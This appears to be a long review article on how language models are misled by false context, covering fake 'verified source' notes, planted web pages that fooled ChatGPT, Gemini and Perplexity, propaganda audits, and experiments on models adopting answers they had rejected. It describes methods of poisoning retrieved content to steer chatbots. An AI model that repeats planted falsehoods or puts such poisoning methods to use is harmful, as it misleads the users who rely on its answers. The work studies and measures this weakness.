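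| Model | All pages | Most relevant page | Most authoritative page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 48.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 42.5% | 63.3% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the models gained little from the full set of pages. Answering from the most relevant page made four of the five models less accurate, while answering from the most authoritative page made all five more accurate. The dataset is small and its topics attract misinformation, so the gains would probably be smaller on everyday questions. Still, the gains suggest that these models had useful information about websites but didn't apply it when they read all the pages together.

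### False source labels

The labels in these tests were either part of an invented world or real web addresses. But a passage can also contain false claims about its own origin. For example, the passage that named Néma as the capital of France cited the French government's official website.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested a false claim of this kind on trivia questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a note beginning "According to the verified source, the answer is" and ending with a wrong answer. The note named no source and gave no evidence. Seven of the eight models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, switched to the note's wrong answer on 45 to 88% of these questions. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

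In all five open-weight models in the study, labeling the wrong answer as a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and labeling it as coming from a "verified source" changed the most, although two intermediate wordings didn't always rank in the expected order. The wrong answer was the same under every label, so its presence in the context can't be the only cause of the effect. A label isn't necessary, though, since GPT-5.5 adopted nearly all of Jeripity Venkata's unsourced sentences when no instruction came with them.

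Most of the models followed the supposed source more often than a user who claimed to be "a domain expert" and "pretty sure" of the same answer. The user's claim sounds less certain, which could explain part of the gap. But when Kumar and Chopra quoted the same claim each time and changed only the description of the speaker, the three open models they tested still followed the "verified expert source" 20 to 50 percentage points more often than the user. Training a model not to give in to its users may therefore leave it open to false claims about sources.

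The main test put the endorsement in a short note. In a further test on four open models, the researchers put it in a block laid out like a retrieved document, though no search took place. Suppressing the internal activity associated with source claims reduced agreement with the wrong answer by about 20 to 31 points, so the models must have agreed with it in at least that share of cases. The flip rates cover only answers that were initially right, so they don't show how often the same note would have corrected a wrong answer, or whether Gemini would have accepted the correction.

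In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models endorsements attributed to people at four levels of expertise in mathematics, law and medicine. Wrong endorsements misled the models more as the stated expertise rose, and made them more confident in their wrong answers.

Academic citations have less predictable effects. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims and tested seven models. (Their benchmark is also called AuthorityBench, but is unrelated to the one by Yao and colleagues.) Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 points. On false claims, they reduced errors in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, and increased them slightly in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. Simple deference to citations doesn't explain these results,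 because it should make models accept more claims, whether true or false.

One explanation is that some models were less likely to accept a claim when its citation didn't fit. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and these did more harm than matching ones in most comparisons. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, but for general knowledge claims the "real" citations were to papers on unrelated subjects.

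The prestige of the journal had no consistent effect. Error rates differed by less than 4 points between the most and least prestigious groups. Circulation had clearly mattered in the experiment with fictional newspapers, but those prompts gave the circulation figures and showed two sources side by side. Here, each prompt showed one citation, and the model had to rely on its training to judge the journal's prestige.

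*LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses "authority bias" differently, to mean a tendency to favour text supplied by the user over text from a database. Li, Guo and colleagues gave six older models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two versions of a passage with different answers, one from the user and one from the database. A false version misled the models more often when the user supplied it, in extreme cases about three times as often. However, the user's message also told the model to "read the following paragraphs" and answer from them, so the models may have been following an instruction rather than trusting a person. When Schuster and colleagues labelled their tables "User" and "AI Assistant", larger models tended to favour the user and smaller ones the assistant, except in the Gemma family, which always favoured the user.

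Whether a label can be trusted depends largely on who attached it. A page's author can't change the address a retrieval system records by editing the page's text. If the system discards the address, as Wan's pipeline did, the model has only the text itself to indicate where the passage came from. A recorded address can still mislead, since anyone can register an official-sounding domain or post a false claim on a well-known site that accepts public contributions.

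## 2024 to 2026: false web pages in the answers of deployed chatbots

To test chatbots that search the web, journalists, researchers and fact-checkers have planted invented claims online and asked the chatbots about false claims already circulating. Unlike laboratory experimenters, they seldom know which passages the model received or what it would have answered without a search. A false answer in these tests therefore doesn't prove that a web page replaced a correct answer the model would otherwise have given.

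### An invented hot-dog contest

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain followed up a tip that a single blog post could change what chatbots tell people. He described what he did in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. In it, he claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among tech journalists and listed the winners of a recent South Dakota contest, which he had made up. He ranked himself first, ahead of invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to be included.

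Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the Google products were the Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking. This is weak evidence of how well Claude resists false text, because Claude may have treated the page as unreliable or its search may not have returned it.

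The models had no knowledge that contradicted the claim, because nobody had ever ranked technology journalists by their appetite for hot dogs. No other web pages contradicted it either. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reported that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line. Researchers use the term "data void" for a question on which little or no reliable text exists online, so that one false page can dominate the results. The case shows that these products would present a claim as fact when its only source was the website of the man it ranked first, but it doesn't show that a web page can override a known fact.

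Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops. During the interview, the presenter searched Google for the best ones, and the AI Overview described Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly directed traffic with his hoops. By then, Google and OpenAI had told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the hot-dog title from Germain with an article that put her first in a later contest, but a chatbot still named him as champion (he couldn't remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT). He thought his claim had gained support because several blogs and his own BBC article had since repeated it. This would fit the strong effect of repetition that Schuster and colleagues measured. But the BBC article also said that the claim was untrue. If the chatbot retrieved that article, the second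 error was worse than the first, because the model had a page that contradicted the ranking. Germain's recollection alone can't establish whether the chatbot retrieved it.

The commercial examples are more serious and harder to assess. Germain found AI-generated reviews of a medical product that drew on a fake study from its manufacturer, and answers to financial questions that drew on sponsored articles. He also mentioned a study, which he didn't name, in which ChatGPT cited a "best of" list that a company had published with itself in first place in about 44% of cases, though such lists aren't always false.

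### Google's spam policy

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the opening definition in its spam policy. According to Search Engine Land, the old version covered attempts to "manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly", and the new one adds attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, connected the change with the BBC investigation, but Google said it was only clarifying rules it already enforced. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) likewise found no new rules in the update.

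Under the policy, Google can rank an offending site lower or drop it from the results. It finds violations mostly with automated systems and sometimes with human reviewers. Most of the listed offences are techniques, such as hidden text, bought links or masses of near-identical pages. Germain wrote one ordinary article and used none of these techniques. His article could still count as an attempt to manipulate AI responses, but Google would have to infer his purpose from the text. An honest mistake on a similar page would mislead a model just as effectively.

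Google also generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its website. This makes sense for most pages, but it could help a false claim on an established site that lets anyone publish. The policy does not affect ChatGPT or other companies' chatbots, except where they rely on Google's results.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in the answers of language models. In early 2024, her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which too much blue light supposedly turns the eyelids pink. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research before peer review.

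The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April. According to its abstract, the condition affected one in 90,000 people and software could detect it with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, followed on 6 May. Its lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The paper described a randomised trial of "fifty made-up individuals" and credited its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery" and to the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

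Peter Heilig, a professor of medicine, reports in *BIXONIMANIA & CO* that the search-based chatbot Perplexity was describing the prevalence of bixonimania, an invented disease, on 27 April, one day after the first preprint about it appeared. Smithsonian magazine, citing a report in *Nature*, gives three more examples from the same month. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it.

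Osmanovic Thunström attributed the result to training data, in particular Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But it normally takes months to train and release a model, so web search is a much more likely explanation for the answers from April 2024, which could have been based on the blog posts, the first preprint or both. Later models could also have answered from their weights, and the experiment can't distinguish those answers from ones based on search.

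As with the hot dogs, no model could have learned in training that bixonimania was fictitious, and the only pages where this was stated were the fake papers themselves. But this time, a model that can answer textbook questions about light and skin could have found errors by checking the abstracts against that knowledge. Both abstracts describe blue light as having wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The second abstract also reports a stronger effect in people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", though the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI.

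The more obvious jokes may never have reached the models. A system like the one Wan and colleagues built passes the model only the part of a page that best matches the question, and a note about Sideshow Bob wouldn't match a question about sore eyelids. The second preprint also appeared too late to affect the answers from April.

The chatbots' answers depended on how people asked. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalled describing pink eyelids to a chatbot without naming the disease. It first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled these out, mentioned long hours at a screen and been offered several other possibilities. Some of the published answers came from questions about blue light and eyelids, but others came from questions that named bixonimania. A search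 for an invented word can return little except the false pages that introduced it.

A peer-reviewed paper later cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the disease seem more credible to language models. That is plausible, but she reported no comparison of answers before and after the citation. The preprint server withdrew the second paper on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it, and its withdrawal notice for *Bixonimania* gives fabricated content as the reason. The disease now has a Wikipedia article and plenty of press coverage, so the same question would no longer involve a data void.

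### NewsGuard's audits

Tests with planted pages cover one claim at a time, whereas NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and tracks false stories, regularly tests about ten leading chatbots on ten false claims from the news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that NewsGuard words the prompt for each claim in three ways. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes that it is true, and a malicious prompt is meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each chatbot therefore gets 30 prompts.

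One false claim in August 2025 was that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". According to The Decoder, NewsGuard asked chatbots about this claim, which came from a Russian influence operation known as Storm-1516. A model can't rule out a recent remark just because it is absent from the training data. To answer correctly, the model needs a page that denies the quotation or some reason to distrust the pages that contain it.

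The overall results vary a good deal from one round to the next:

| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | – | – |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) emphasises the rise from 18% to 35% and attributes it to web search, which led chatbots to answer news questions they used to decline, using whatever they found online, including propaganda. The table supports part of this explanation, since chatbots stopped declining and both false and correct answers became more common. In its press release (2025), NewsGuard acknowledges that a broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%.

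The drop in refusals explains only part of the increase. In August 2024, chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and were wrong on 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. A year later, 35% were false. The chatbots may have become worse at judging claims, the questions they used to decline may have been the hardest ones, or the claims in August 2025 may have been more difficult. NewsGuard didn't run the same chatbots with search switched off, which would have tested its explanation directly.

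The choice of claims probably affects the false-claim rate a great deal. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a rate of 20%, one month before the 35%, and chatbots are unlikely to have deteriorated that much in a month. With ten claims in a round, a single claim that every chatbot repeated in all three forms would add ten points to the average. Comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have given a rise of two points instead of seventeen.

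The scores for individual chatbots are based on even fewer answers, about 30 each. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in three answers (10%) and Gemini in five (17%). Perplexity's change is too large to dismiss because of the small sample. Euronews (2025) reported that the chatbot's rate rose from zero in August 2024 to 46% a year later, or about 14 of 30 answers. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had the highest rate, at 57%.

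The malicious prompts cause a different problem, because a chatbot that writes a false story for a user trying to get round its safeguards may be following the user's instructions, whatever its search returned. That is still a failure of the product, but a false web page may have played no part in it. Replies to neutral questions are the best evidence of whether a page misled the model, and the combined rate doesn't separate them from replies to malicious prompts.

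NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells data that AI companies use to fine-tune their models and build safeguards, so evidence that chatbots handle the news badly helps its business. That is a reason to want other people to repeat its counts, though it doesn't make them wrong. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) covers 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and puts the rate at more than 28%, within the range of the previous summer. The public summary of the next round, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no overall rate.

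### Kremlin-linked sites and data voids

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers. It suspected that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods so that these would enter training data or the search results that chatbots use. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, questioned the report, criticising NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged a claim as disinformation.

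On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through the ordinary web interfaces. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three dealt with broad claims that the mainstream press had already debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, with names and places too specific for anyone to have debunked them. They asked every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. They read every answer and recorded whether it confirmed the false claim and whether it linked to a Pravda site.

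Only 21 answers, or 5%, confirmed a false claim, and 34, or 8%, linked to a Pravda site. Fourteen of the links came in answers to NewsGuard's questions, 20 in answers to the obscure ones, and none in answers about the three broad claims. If chatbots had absorbed Pravda's material generally, some links should have appeared there too. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite these sites when a question falls into a data void and the search finds nothing better.

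That is a reasonable explanation of the links, though three broad questions are a small sample. It explains the false answers less well, because only four of the 21 used a Pravda link to support the claim. Based on the published rates, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini may have relied on other unreliable pages, accepted what the question implied or made something up. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out invention, but they think it is unlikely to be the main cause because several chatbots confirmed the same claims and none produced fake web addresses.

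Copilot also did worse than the low average suggests. It gave 104 of the answers, so it must have linked to a Pravda site in roughly three out of ten of them. Most answers with such links warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation. But about a third of the answers that linked to a Pravda site without endorsing the claim presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda site undeserved credibility.

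Grooming and data voids are also less opposed than the study's title suggests. A campaign that publishes a huge number of stories will have the most influence on questions nobody else has written about, whether or not it chose them for that reason. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network deliberately targets such gaps, since it mostly republishes and translates whatever pro-Kremlin outlets produce. A false answer misinforms the user equally whether it results from grooming or a data void, but the distinction matters for prevention because reliable reporting can fill a data void but would not remove a falsehood from a model's weights.

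When the researchers compared Gemini's answers to the same question, the answers were inconsistent about the false claim 17% of the time. The rate for the other three chatbots was 3 to 4%. A single screenshot of a chatbot repeating or refuting propaganda may therefore not represent what most users would see.

### Chatbots, AI summaries and ordinary search

The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test whether people would do better with an ordinary search engine than with a chatbot, which the tests above do not show. NPR published the comparison in August 2026 as *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The two organizations wrote 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. They put the questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines, then compared the answers with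 NewsGuard's fact-checks.

Chatbots refuted the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled that June, all the chatbots corrected the premise, and Gemini traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Such a warning would have solved the hot-dog problem by telling the user who was making the claim.

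To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot as failing only if it didn't challenge the false narrative at all, and a search engine only if every relevant link on its first page offered only false information. This was lenient towards search engines, since one accurate link was enough to pass, but chatbots still failed less often. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, so they probably handled the same kind of material better rather than avoiding it.

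The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's AI Overviews refuted most of the false narratives, Bing's summaries failed to refute most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google produced a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, but Bing produced one for fewer than half, so its result is based on very few answers.

The chatbots' results look far better than those from Lai and Huang's laboratory test on recent events. The two tests used different models and different evidence. Lai and Huang supplied a single false report, whereas a search about the monastery could also return accurate news and fact-checks. The models' training data in both tests probably contained little or nothing about the events, so the accurate pages may account for much of the difference. NPR didn't break down its results by how much accurate reporting existed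 for each question, which would have tested this explanation.

The companies disputed parts of the comparison. Google called the questions "rare" and said that some of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links. Thirty questions about state propaganda can't measure how often ordinary users receive false answers, but they do test how a product handles difficult questions. Google also said that it had updated some of the responses, and Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had sent it. These changes fix known failures, but there is no evidence yet that they help with new false stories.

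NewsGuard helped to write the questions and supplied the fact-checks, so the test was not an independent check of its earlier audits. All the questions were in English, and NPR pointed to a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese.

### When a correction appears online

False stories often spread before anyone has checked them. NewsGuard's June 2025 report described how chatbots can find a false claim during fast-moving events before accurate reporting exists. Such a data void may last only a few days.

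Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, saw something similar in a trial that asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. In one case, most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window, supposedly from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window, was real. This error may have had little to do with false pages, since a model can also misjudge an image by itself. The total of 39 is not an error rate, and Full Fact chose claims that were likely to cause trouble.

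Some chatbots gave the right answer when Full Fact asked again days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. This is consistent with the first answers being wrong because no correction was available yet. Random variation or an update to the chatbot could also explain a changed answer, but not why the new answers so often cited a fact-check. In several other cases, the chatbots kept giving incorrect information.

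## 2026: why a model can reject a false answer and still give it

When a chatbot repeats a false claim, an outsider can't tell whether it could have recognised the error. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested models' ability to recognise a false answer separately from their ability to avoid giving it. They gave 12 open-weight models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, problems from eight areas: arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logical constraints, physics, DNA sequences, quantum mechanics and genetics. Their preprint reports more than ten million trials.

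The models received short suggested answers rather than passages. A typical suggestion was "For reference, my calculator showed 137", with no argument or supporting detail. The results can't show how coherence, relevance or style affects a model's ability to reject a false claim. But the simple format let the researchers measure how likely a model was to give a false answer before anyone suggested it.

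### Answering, checking and using

The calculator's 137 was a suggested answer to 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. Kawada and Kellis used each problem in three kinds of trial. In an answering trial, the model saw only the problem. In a checking trial, it saw the problem and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. In a use trial, it received the same proposed answer from a user or a tool and had to solve the problem itself. Each trial had a separate prompt, so the model in a use trial couldn't see its verdict from the checking trial.

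Most earlier experiments on false passages compared a model's answers with and without the passage. That shows whether the passage changed the answer, but not whether the model could have spotted the error. A model can be much better at spotting errors than at answering correctly, because checking a proposed solution is often much easier than finding one.

### How a suggestion changes the odds

Before anyone suggests an answer, a model already gives some probability to each answer it might write. Kawada and Kellis measured these probabilities, added the suggestion and measured them again. The change roughly followed this law:

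log(p_s / p_c) = w × log(q_s / q_c) + tilt

Here s is the suggested answer, c is the correct one, and q and p are probabilities before and after the suggestion. Under the law, the final log-odds equal a weight, w, times the prior log-odds, plus a tilt. The weight determines how much of the model's original preference survives, and the tilt measures how strongly the suggestion pushes the model towards s.

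For a rational receiver, one that updates by Bayes' rule, w is 1 because the original odds count in full. The tilt then depends only on the source. If a source is right 95% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, hearing that answer should multiply its odds by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, which is a tilt of about 3. If the source's mistakes are instead spread evenly over 100 wrong answers, each one is 100 times less likely to come up, so hearing it should multiply its odds by 1,900, a tilt of about 7.5.

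Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 and a false one 0.01, and then receives the false one as a suggestion with a tilt of 3:

| Step | Rational receiver, w = 1 | Discounting receiver, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior log-odds of the false answer | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| After multiplying by w | −4.5 | −1.8 |
| After adding the tilt | −1.5 | 1.2 |
| Final odds, false to correct | 0.22 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

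The rational receiver keeps the correct answer, but the other receiver gives it up, even though the correct answer started out 90 times more likely than the false one. A low w also makes a model easier to correct. If the false answer had started out 90 times more likely and the suggestion had been true, the same arithmetic would have moved the model to the correct answer at odds of 3.3 to 1.

On arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested. It was below 1 in all 51 model-task combinations where they could measure it. Models discounted their own preferences more when the suggestion came from a tool (w between 0.00 and 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85).

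The measured tilts for the suggested answer ranged from 7 to 36, much larger than the 3 in the example, although the correct answer also gained up to 6.3. A net tilt of 7 would make the false answer win at 12 to 1 even for a receiver with w = 1, so the low weight isn't the only reason these models adopted false answers.

A large tilt isn't always a mistake either, since calculators are nearly always right and the prompts didn't say how reliable this one was. A weight below 1 departs more clearly from Bayes' rule, but it may also be defensible, because a model whose first answers tend to be overconfident would be right to discount them.

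### A model's own typical errors

The law predicts that if a model already leans towards a wrong answer, a weaker suggestion will be enough to make the model give it. To test this, Kawada and Kellis sampled 48 answers to each problem and found each model's most common mistake. They then suggested either that mistake or a wrong number that the model had never given but that was about as far from the correct answer.

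Gemma-4-31B adopted its own typical mistake 65.4% of the time and the comparison numbers 6.4%. The two Llama models with 70 billion weights adopted their typical mistakes 99% of the time and the comparison numbers 63 to 66%. In *ClashEval*, models adopted small errors more often than large ones. Here the two kinds of error were about the same size, so familiarity to the model must have had a separate effect.

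Two sources that are wrong equally often can therefore do different amounts of damage. By the same reasoning, a web page that repeats a mistake the model tends to make should be more dangerous than one with an arbitrary error, though the study didn't test web pages. A test that plants random wrong values could underestimate that danger.

### Why the same suggestion can help or harm

Suggesting a slightly wrong number sometimes led models to the right answer. On problems models almost never solved alone, it raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. The share fell from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they solved alone 76.3% of the time, and from 100% to 40.8% on problems they always solved alone. These figures compare hard and easy problems, so the same model could be weak on one problem and strong on another.

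A wrong suggestion can hardly lower the accuracy of a model that rarely solves the problem on its own. It can even help if it is close to the right answer, because a suggestion raised the probability of nearby numbers as well as that of the suggested number. A model that usually solves the problem gains little from a correct suggestion, but a wrong one can replace its correct answer.

Kawada and Kellis calculated how reliable a source must be to help on balance:

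break-even reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy with a wrong suggestion) / (accuracy with a right suggestion − accuracy with a wrong suggestion)

Models solved one group of problems 76.3% of the time alone and 22.4% of the time with a wrong suggestion. If a right suggestion raised accuracy on these problems to 95%, the source of the suggestions would have to be right at least 74% of the time to improve accuracy overall. On the hardest problems, the same calculation gives a negative percentage, so even a source that is always slightly wrong would help.

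No fixed rule about whether to consult a source was therefore best for every problem. But when the source was right 80% of the time and slightly wrong otherwise, all nine models did better by always consulting it than by never consulting it. Their accuracy was at most 9.5 percentage points lower when they always consulted it than if they had known exactly when to do so, and 18 to 35 points lower when they never consulted it.

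### Rejected in one trial, adopted in another

The gap between checking and use was clearest in logic puzzles. Each puzzle has 8 to 14 true-or-false variables and a list of clauses that must all hold. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only takes going through the list. For example, the clause "NOT x2 OR NOT x4 OR x8" holds if x2 is false, x4 is false or x8 is true. In one use trial, a tool returned a solution that breaks this clause because x2 and x4 are true and x8 is false.

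In the checking trials, the models could write out their working before ending with "valid" or "invalid". Every proposed solution broke at least one clause, and 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of them. In the use trials, the models had to give a value for every variable "and nothing else". They adopted the solutions they had rejected 93 to 100% of the time. These are five of the models:

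| Model | False solutions rejected when checking | Rejected solutions adopted in use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 95.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 100% |
| Ministral-3B | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Ministral-14B | 99.5% | 93.0% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models could show their working only in the checking trials. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict instead, ten of the 12 models did little better than chance at telling valid solutions from invalid ones. Most models in a use trial may therefore have reached no verdict on the solution, rather than reaching one and ignoring it. They could have rejected the solution if the format had let them work through the clauses.

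The models also had no way to decline in the use trials. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided, so it would probably have given a wrong solution even if it had distrusted the one supplied. And since the checking trials with working contained no valid solutions, a model that called everything invalid would have scored 100%. A separate test of single clauses suggests that most models could do more than reject everything, since eleven scored between 67 and 100% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

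Gemma-4-31B provides a fairer comparison because it had some ability to judge a whole solution in one word, scoring 68% on the same measure. It still adopted 96.6% of the solutions it had rejected in one word. For at least this model, the lack of working space in the use trials can't explain the whole gap.

The gap also appeared in physics and DNA problems. Where a model's checks were informative, it still adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers it had rejected. In 34 of 42 combinations of model and problem type, the adoption rate for rejected answers was within one percentage point of the rate for all wrong answers, so rejecting an answer made almost no difference to whether the model adopted it.

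The exception was a task in which the models had to reverse a DNA sequence and replace each letter with its partner. A model can check an answer to this task one letter at a time, and the models adopted fewer of the answers they had rejected. Checks that take little work may be more likely to affect an answer, but one task is limited evidence for a general rule.

### When extended reasoning helped

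For the physics and DNA problems, Kawada and Kellis also ran use trials in which the models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working, but ten of the 12 models typically wrote no more than 33.

Gemma-4-31B did use the chance to reason. On electrical circuits and a DNA search task, it adopted 93% of the wrong answers when it had to reply at once. When it could work through the problem first, it adopted 45% in the third of trials with the shortest working and 21% in the third with the longest. Problems that prompted longer working may have differed in other ways, but the drop from 93% shows that reasoning helped. Gemma-4-31B was also the only model that replaced a wrong suggestion with the correct answer more often than it adopted the suggestion.

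The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning mode. Many current products use such a mode, so the models in those products may behave more like Gemma-4-31B than like the other 11.

When a suggestion conflicted with a model's own calculation on linear equations, the model sometimes kept calculating, checking and starting again without reaching an answer. Llama-3.1-70B gave no readable answer in 25,589 of 193,536 such trials, nearly always because it ran out of space. A system that adds a checking step therefore has to make sure that the check finishes and that its result can change the answer.

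### How much evidence a piece of text counts for

The weight w measures how much a model's original preference counts after a suggestion. In a related study, *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many new observations the evidence already in the context is worth. They used coin tosses, for which the right update is known exactly.

A model's answer, like a person's estimate, doesn't by itself show how easily new evidence would change it. Someone who starts with no expectation about a coin and sees one head in two tosses should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. The estimate should be the same after 20 heads in 40 tosses. But one more head should raise the first estimate to 60% and the second only to about 51%, because the second is based on more evidence.

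Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a one-sentence summary with the number of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. The list and the summary contain the same evidence, so each should count as 64 observations. The list counted as 20 to 53 and the summary as 9 to 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The largest model, with 397 billion weights, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

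Three of the models came close when they reasoned first. They wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum, which gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. When they miscounted, they answered from the wrong total. Two recent commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave both forms a weight near 64, although Claude's reasoning step can't be switched off.

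A web page can also report its evidence case by case or as a total. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that this choice could change how much weight a model gives the evidence, though they didn't test retrieved text. Their result gives another reason why reasoning might help, since reasoning can reveal how much evidence there is as well as errors in it.

Kawada and Kellis found that when two suggestions agreed, the second added less influence than the first. If the two differed in strength, the later one had more influence than its strength alone would explain. An exact copy of a tool's message usually added very little. This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who found that repeating one user's table moved models by 30 percentage points. However, the two experiments used different models, and a tool message with one number is much shorter than a table. Schuster's records were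 also fictional, so the models had no answer of their own. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

### How the suggestion reaches the answer

Kawada and Kellis altered the models' internal calculations to see how a suggestion changes an answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers that the next layer uses.

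In one experiment, researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same problem with two different wrong suggestions. They copied the model's internal state at the suggested number from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Up to layer 17 of 32, this had the same effect as changing the number in the prompt. In later layers, this effect shrank, and the effect of copying the state at the position where the model writes its answer grew. The two effects were equal about 79% of the way through the network, and 81% of the way through Qwen3-8B. The suggestion therefore affects the answer position mostly in the later layers. However, copying the state at the answer position changed the preferred answer for only 19% of the problems at any layer.

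Blocking Llama from reading the suggested number in layers 20 to 28 reduced the geometric mean probability of the wrong answer from about 56% to 13%, compared with 6% when the prompt had no suggestion. Blocking other words in the question had almost no effect.

When the researchers left the number in the same place but attributed it to an unrelated problem, Llama gave it as the answer 33.1% of the time, down from 85.7%, so the model wasn't simply copying any number it saw. A suggested answer worked mainly by raising its own rank among possible answers. It changed the correct answer's rank a ninth as much.

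### An error signal that may not affect the answer

Some wrong answers to an arithmetic problem are easy to rule out. The last digit of 4 × 28 + 15 must be 7, because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 is 7. Checking the last digit therefore rules out a suggested answer of 138 but not 137, although both are wrong.

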